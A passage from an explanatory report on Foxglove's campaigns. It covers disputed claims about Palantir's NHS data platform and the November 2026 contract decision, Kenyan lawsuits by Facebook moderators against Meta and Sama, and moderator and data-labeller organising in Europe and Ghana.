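| B | 1,000 | 950 | −50 | 900 | +50 |
| Total | 2,000 | 2,050 | +50 | 2,050 | 0 |

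Hospital A had just hired more surgeons and would have done even better without the tool. Hospital B had closed an operating theatre for repairs, and its numbers would have fallen further without the tool. NHS England's method would attribute 50 extra operations to the tool, although the tool's total effect was zero. Foxglove's method would show half the hospitals doing worse, although the tool helped the one whose numbers fell. In reality, nobody can observe the figures in the "without the tool" column, so researchers have to estimate them from similar hospitals that don't use the tool.

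Foxglove's 30% figure shows that results differed widely between hospitals in ways that were not visible in the national total, so ministers could not assume every trust had gained. It is not evidence that Palantir's software reduces the number of operations, because some hospitals would have done fewer anyway due to staff shortages, building work or chance.

The Health Foundation, an independent charity, examined another FDP tool, OPTICA, which hospitals use when discharging patients. In a letter to the regulator, Dixon wrote that the charity had found no measurable improvement in discharge performance at the trusts using it, but that it might still be useful to staff or have other benefits.

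### What the regulator said

The Office for Statistics Regulation reported its findings on 22 July in *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)*. It welcomed the new sentence and said it understood why many people had seen it as a significant change. NHS England maintained that the earlier version had never claimed to prove causation. It agreed to put the warning on the main page, publish a timetable for releasing figures for each trust, and make clear that it had not verified the case studies, which users of the platform had written. It had also commissioned Imperial College London to evaluate the platform independently.

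The regulator also considered complaints that NHS England had suppressed criticism of the platform. It was satisfied that the statisticians were independent, but said they should have more influence over what press teams and ministers' offices published. It expected NHS England to make sure that ministers presented FDP figures clearly and accurately, and said it would monitor this.

Foxglove says in *Email your MP about Palantir's NHS contract* (2026) that ministers repeated the 100,000 claim in Parliament at least eight times after NHS England's admission, and that the government refused MPs' requests to withdraw it. In October, Foxglove collected these criticisms in a report, *The reality of Palantir's work with the NHS* (2026), which also covers the company's lobbying. Good Law Project went further and said the regulator had branded the figure "misleading", but the regulator's statement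 does not use that word.

NHS England's claim that 137 trusts were reporting benefits from the platform came under attack on 2 November. Of the trusts it listed, 29 said that the system was not live or that they used none of its applications. Medact, a medical charity that wants Palantir out of the NHS, discovered this through more than 100 freedom of information requests, and Robert Booth reported it in the Guardian. Stanciuc (2026) quotes several of the replies in *29 NHS trusts said to benefit from Palantir don’t use it*. University Hospitals of North Midlands, for example, said it did not intend to introduce the platform.

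NHS England said its list included trusts that used the platform for back-office work. For example, it counted Torbay and South Devon as live because the trust had systems for submitting data. This may explain some of the discrepancy, but few readers would take "realising benefits" to include a hospital that says it is not using the software. Palantir responded that trusts using its software had recorded 117,000 additional operations, a figure with the same weakness as the earlier one.

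### The decision of November 2026

On 16 November Frith told MPs that the government would not use the break clause. The contract would run for two more years, which Frith called "a bridge, not the destination", and end in 2029. A tender for its successor would start in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. The tender would favour open standards and give British technology more opportunity, but foreign companies could bid. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to end Palantir’s NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now* that Frith did not say whether Palantir would be allowed to bid.

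Ministers had reportedly concluded that replacing Palantir within four months, before the first three years ended, was impractical. Foxglove called this "nonsense" ten days before the announcement. It pointed to a section of the contract that requires Palantir to provide up to 24 months of support if the NHS ends the agreement (Hegarty (2026), in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*). The NHS could therefore have given notice without a replacement ready.

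Foxglove was right that a four-month deadline was not a reason to extend. But 24 months of support from March 2027 would also have lasted until March 2029, so hospitals might have used Palantir's software for about as long either way. Using the break clause would have made Palantir's departure the default and put pressure on the NHS to begin the tender at once. Extending the contract gives officials longer to plan and spares hospitals the uncertainty of relying on a supplier that has been told to leave. It also gives Palantir two more years to expand its role before the NHS chooses a successor.

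Good Law Project, the more enthusiastic of the two campaign groups, called the decision an "incredible government climbdown" but warned that Palantir could use the transition to embed itself further (*WIN*, 2026). In *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* (Hegarty, 2026), Foxglove welcomed a possible "big step forward" but objected to the extension, which it said looked like the dependence it had long warned about. It also said that ministers would have approved the contract months earlier without its work and that of its partners, though this is hard to verify.

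Palantir called the outcome "good news for patients and for the NHS" and promised to invest more in Britain. According to Foxglove, Palantir's chief lobbyist emailed MPs to say the company would use the extra time to position itself better for future contracts.

The campaigners did not get the early exit they demanded, but the government gave up the option of keeping the contract until 2031. How much that matters depends on whether ministers keep to a tight timetable. An 18-month tender that starts in July 2027 would finish around January 2029, leaving about two months to move hospitals to a new system. If it started in December, it would finish after the contract ends. Imperial's final report on whether the platform works is also due in 2029, too late to influence most of the tender. Foxglove has said it will oppose any further extension.

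## Suing Meta in Kenya and campaigning for tech workers

Since May 2022 Foxglove has supported people who used to moderate Facebook from an office in Nairobi. In two cases, they are suing Meta, which owns Facebook, and the outsourcing firms involved. Kenyan courts have repeatedly refused to release Meta from the cases, but no court has yet decided whether Meta employed the moderators, whether the work made them ill or whether their dismissal was unlawful.

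### From Meta to the moderator

From 2019, the San Francisco outsourcing firm Sama ran the Nairobi office that reviewed Facebook posts from Eastern and Southern Africa. Sama recruited moderators in several African countries, so many of them depended on it for their work permits. They signed contracts with Sama but did the work in Facebook's own software. Sama also told the court that it dealt with Meta through another contractor, which it did not name.

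The moderators say they earned about $2.20 an hour, while people doing the same job in Europe and the United States earned $18 to $20. Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, describes their court papers. One man said nobody at his interview had warned him what the job involved. On his first day he watched militants make five men dig their own graves and then kill them. Another moderator saw the faces of friends within weeks of starting, according to Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*. The moderators say Sama offered "wellness counselling" when they needed psychiatric care.

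Sama called the first allegations "disappointing and inaccurate", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Former employee sues Meta & its contractor Sama for alleged human trafficking*. Sama, Meta and Majorel, the firm Meta chose to replace Sama, say that professionals looked after the moderators' mental health. Meta also says it never employed the moderators.

Mercy Mutemi, of the Nairobi firm Nzili & Sumbi Advocates, leads the legal team and argues the cases in court. Foxglove works on the cases with Mutemi, publicises them and raises money. After the moderators lost their pay, it collected donations for their living expenses, according to Foxglove's *Big win in Kenya!*

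### Daniel Motaung's petition

Daniel Motaung, a South African whom Sama had brought to Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta in Kenya's employment court in May 2022. His petition alleges forced labour, mental injury and union-busting, according to JURIST's *Meta sued in Kenya over poor working conditions* (2022). He seeks compensation and wants outsourced moderators to have the same healthcare and pay scale as Meta's own staff. He also asks for an independent human rights audit of the office and protection of the right to unionise, Reuters reported. A month after he sued, Meta and Sama asked the court to stop him from talking to the press.

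Meta's main defence was that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it. It said its companies are registered in the United States and Ireland and do no business in Kenya, so Kenya's constitution does not bind them. It also said Motaung's contract was with Sama, which accepts that it was his employer. Mutemi replied that Facebook has millions of Kenyan users, earns money from them and pays Kenya's digital services tax. The alleged abuses also took place in Nairobi.

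In February 2023 a judge refused to remove Meta from the case. Motaung had not obtained the court's permission to serve papers on a company abroad, and the judge thought it fairer to let him correct that than to throw out his claim. This decision was narrower than the one described in news reports, which presented it as a ruling that Meta could be sued in Kenya. Motaung obtained permission in January 2024.

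### The mass dismissal

In January 2023 Sama announced that it was leaving content moderation and would make 260 moderators redundant, according to MyJoyOnline. Meta moved the work to Majorel. Forty-three moderators sued in March, and others soon joined them. They say that the redundancies were a sham, carried out in retaliation for Motaung's petition, and that Majorel refused to hire people who had worked for Sama. Sama says it consulted staff and abolished every moderator's post because it was closing that part of its business. Majorel says it was free to choose its own recruits.

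Reports put the number of petitioners between 183 and 187. The title of an April 2023 ruling, Kenya Law's *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others*, gives 183, while the Court of Appeal later counted 184.

The employment court froze the dismissals in March 2023 and rejected Meta's objections to its jurisdiction in April. On 2 June another judge, Byram Ongaya, found that Meta was the moderators' "principal" employer and that Sama was only its agent. Meta owned the work, provided the digital workspace, set the rules, measured performance and determined the pay. Sama recruited and trained people, gave them an office and handled personnel matters. The companies had not shown the judge the outsourcing contract, which might have supported a different view.

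Ongaya also issued interim orders, to last until the trial. The companies had to:

- keep the moderators' contracts running, even those about to expire;
- provide proper medical and psychiatric care;
- sort out the immigration status of foreign moderators.

Meta could not give the work to Majorel's recruits unless the existing moderators kept their jobs on the same or better terms.

In August the parties agreed to try mediation, with 21 days to settle. The talks had collapsed by October, according to Newsday. Mutemi accused the companies of "buying time" (quoted in Nothias, *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*). The moderators then asked the court to hold Meta in contempt for not paying their wages. In December the judge, Mathews Nduma Nderi, refused, finding that Meta had not "deliberately and contemptuously" broken the order (Reuters, *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt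 of court*, 2023). Foxglove's Martha Dark said the June ruling remained the most important one (DW, *Facebook parent Meta not in contempt*).

### The two appeal judgments

On 20 September 2024 the Court of Appeal issued two judgments. In the first, *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (Kenya Law, 2024), it dismissed Meta's appeals on jurisdiction. The judges said Meta was really making claims of fact, that it did no business in Kenya and had not employed the moderators, rather than questioning the employment court's power to hear such a dispute. A court can settle those claims only by hearing evidence, and Meta had not supported its applications with sworn statements.

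Meta therefore could not get out of the cases early, but it can make the same arguments at trial and may still win on them.

The second judgment, Kenya Law's *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), went against the moderators. It set aside the whole June 2023 ruling, including the finding that Meta was the principal employer and the order for psychiatric care. The judges said Ongaya had decided disputed facts before the trial, on untested evidence, and had in effect written a final judgment. They did not say that Ongaya was wrong about Meta's role.

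In its announcement, Foxglove called the first judgment an "emphatic" win and did not mention the second. Nothias, an academic at New York University, also describes the "true employer" ruling without saying that the appeal judges had overturned it. Campaigners elsewhere can cite Ongaya's reasoning as an example of how a judge might look past an outsourcing contract to identify the true employer, but not as Kenyan law.

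### Towards a trial

Meta then sought to appeal to Kenya's Supreme Court and asked the employment court to pause the dismissal case in the meantime. Nduma refused in 2025, saying the court had to hear the petition (Nation.Africa's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook*). The next rulings were due on 12 February 2026, but the court postponed them. Kiana Monique Arendse, one of the petitioners, said the long dispute had made it harder to find work and support a family, according to AllAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026).

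In April 2026 the court ordered Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, to face cross-examination. O'Hanlon had sworn that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissing moderators and that its moderation system had no surveillance features, claims the petitioners call misleading. People who had given statements for Sama and for Kenya's workplace safety authorities must testify too. The court also refused to dismiss Motaung's amended petition, which it is now hearing together with the case over the moderators' dismissal. Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* said a hearing date was expected.

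This step matters because Ongaya's finding rested on who controlled the work, and the moderators' lawyers will now be able to question the people who say that Meta did not control it. The medical evidence has also grown since 2023, when the moderators had produced one medical report, on a case of insomnia. A psychiatrist has since examined 140 of them and found that many still showed signs of post-traumatic stress or major depression a year after leaving, according to News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health*. The companies can still dispute how much of this the job caused.

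### The Ethiopia case

The third lawsuit, which Foxglove also supports, concerns the content Facebook showed users during the war in Tigray. Abrham Meareg's father, a chemistry professor from Ethiopia's Tigrayan minority, was shot dead outside his home in November 2021, three weeks after Facebook posts began to incite people against him. Meareg, the Amnesty International adviser Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan rights group, sued Meta in December 2022. They say its algorithms spread hatred during the war and that it failed to remove dangerous posts. They want Meta to stop promoting such content, hire enough moderators who know the relevant languages and set up a fund for victims.

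The $1.6 billion that some reports attach to the moderators' case probably comes from that fund. Nothias gives 1.6 billion as the size of the fund, while Newsday says the dismissed moderators are seeking $1.6 billion. Kenyan reports put the moderators' claim at 25.9 billion shillings, roughly $200 million. Nothias also calls the Ethiopia case by the name of the dismissal case. Its name in court, according to Kenya Law, is *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025).

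Meta argued that it was not registered in Kenya and that Facebook's terms of service sent such disputes to American courts. In April 2025 the High Court rejected this because Facebook posts were being reviewed in Nairobi when the petitioners sued (Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). The court sent the case to a panel of several judges because it raised new legal questions, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025). The court was due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence on 12 November 2026.

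The ruling relied on the Nairobi office, which Sama stopped running for Facebook in March 2023, so it may be less useful against a company that has no moderators in Kenya.

### Campaigns in Europe

Foxglove's work with moderators began in Europe. In November 2020 more than 200 moderators signed an open letter to Facebook that Foxglove helped organise. They asked Facebook to let them work from home during the pandemic, give them hazard pay and proper psychiatric care, and employ them directly. Facebook replied that most of its reviewers were already working from home and that all had access to support. In May 2021 Isabella Plunkett, who moderated Facebook for an outsourcing firm in Dublin, described the work to an Irish parliamentary committee, although she had signed a confidentiality agreement. The campaign made it easier for moderators to speak publicly, but Facebook continued to outsource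 the job.

In March 2023, Foxglove and the German trade union ver.di helped bring moderators from several companies together in Berlin. The moderators called for better pay, mental health care and the freedom to organise. In June 2023, Cengiz Haksöz, who worked for the outsourcing firm Telus in Essen, told a committee of the German parliament about the strain of the job. Telus then suspended him.

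Foxglove has backed TikTok moderators in Kenya and the UK. In 2023 James Oyange Odhiambo, who had reviewed TikTok videos for Majorel in Nairobi, threatened to sue, saying he had lost his job for demanding better conditions. Moderators in London brought a claim after TikTok cut several hundred jobs in 2025, shortly before a planned vote on union recognition. They called the cuts union-busting. TikTok said it was reorganising and using more AI.

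Foxglove also supported the GMB union's legal challenge over Amazon's Coventry warehouse, where Amazon had displayed QR codes that generated an email cancelling a worker's union membership. GMB said this unlawfully pressured workers to leave the union, while Amazon said it was answering questions from staff. In July 2024 GMB lost the vote on union recognition at Coventry by 28 votes, so it did not win the right to bargain collectively for workers there.

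### Ghana and the people who label data for AI

In April 2025 Foxglove and a Ghanaian law firm, Agency Seven Seven, said they were preparing claims for moderators in Accra who reviewed Meta's content for Majorel. The moderators described depression, insomnia and low basic pay, much like the complaints of moderators in Nairobi. Majorel's parent company, Teleperformance, denied mistreating them and said it provided psychological support.

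People who label data to train AI systems often work for the same outsourcing firms as moderators and see similar material. In May 2024 Foxglove published a letter to President Biden from 97 Kenyan data labellers, moderators and other AI workers, who compared their conditions to modern slavery. In the letter, which had no legal force, they asked the United States to protect workers like them in its trade talks with Kenya.

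A lawsuit filed in August 2026 may give labellers more leverage. Thirty former Sama workers sued Sama and Meta for 3.6 billion shillings. News reports call them moderators, but some of their work was labelling images and audio for AI, including video from Meta's smart glasses. One man said that everything on his screen on his first day was sexual. The workers want the court to strike down their confidentiality agreements. Foxglove does not appear to be involved, and the workers' lawyer, Lawrence Kiptanui, is not from the firm representing the moderators in the older cases.

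### Do the lawsuits drive jobs away?

Critics of these cases worry that companies will move the work to a country where nobody sues them, and there is some evidence for this. Majorel told the Court of Appeal that the June 2023 orders had stopped it from moderating content and forced it to make more than 200 people redundant that December. Meta also had content moderated in Accra, so it had somewhere else to send the work. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta (Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026)). Kenya's government is keen to attract outsourcing and has effectively sided with Meta, according to Gathimba.

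The evidence that litigation caused these job losses is weaker in some cases than in others. Majorel's job cuts resulted directly from an interim order, but the Court of Appeal has since cancelled that order, and Majorel had hired those staff to replace other Kenyan-based workers. Sama's 2026 redundancies followed Meta's withdrawal, which Capital FM does not link to the lawsuits. One of the workers who sued in August says that Sama declared their jobs redundant after details of the smart-glasses project leaked, so bad publicity may have mattered more than the lawsuits. The industry has not collapsed, and The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, was still writing about an outsourcing "boom" in November 2026 (Nabiswa, in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*).

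The moderators say they lost their jobs because Motaung sued. They argue that this was illegal retaliation and that a court should make such retaliation expensive. If they win, Meta could no longer avoid responsibility in Kenya by changing contractors, though it could still move the work abroad. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, an African technology rights group, wants tighter regulation of the whole outsourcing industry as well as compensation. Regulation would cover workers who never sue, but it would give companies the same reason to leave Kenya unless other countries adopted similar rules.
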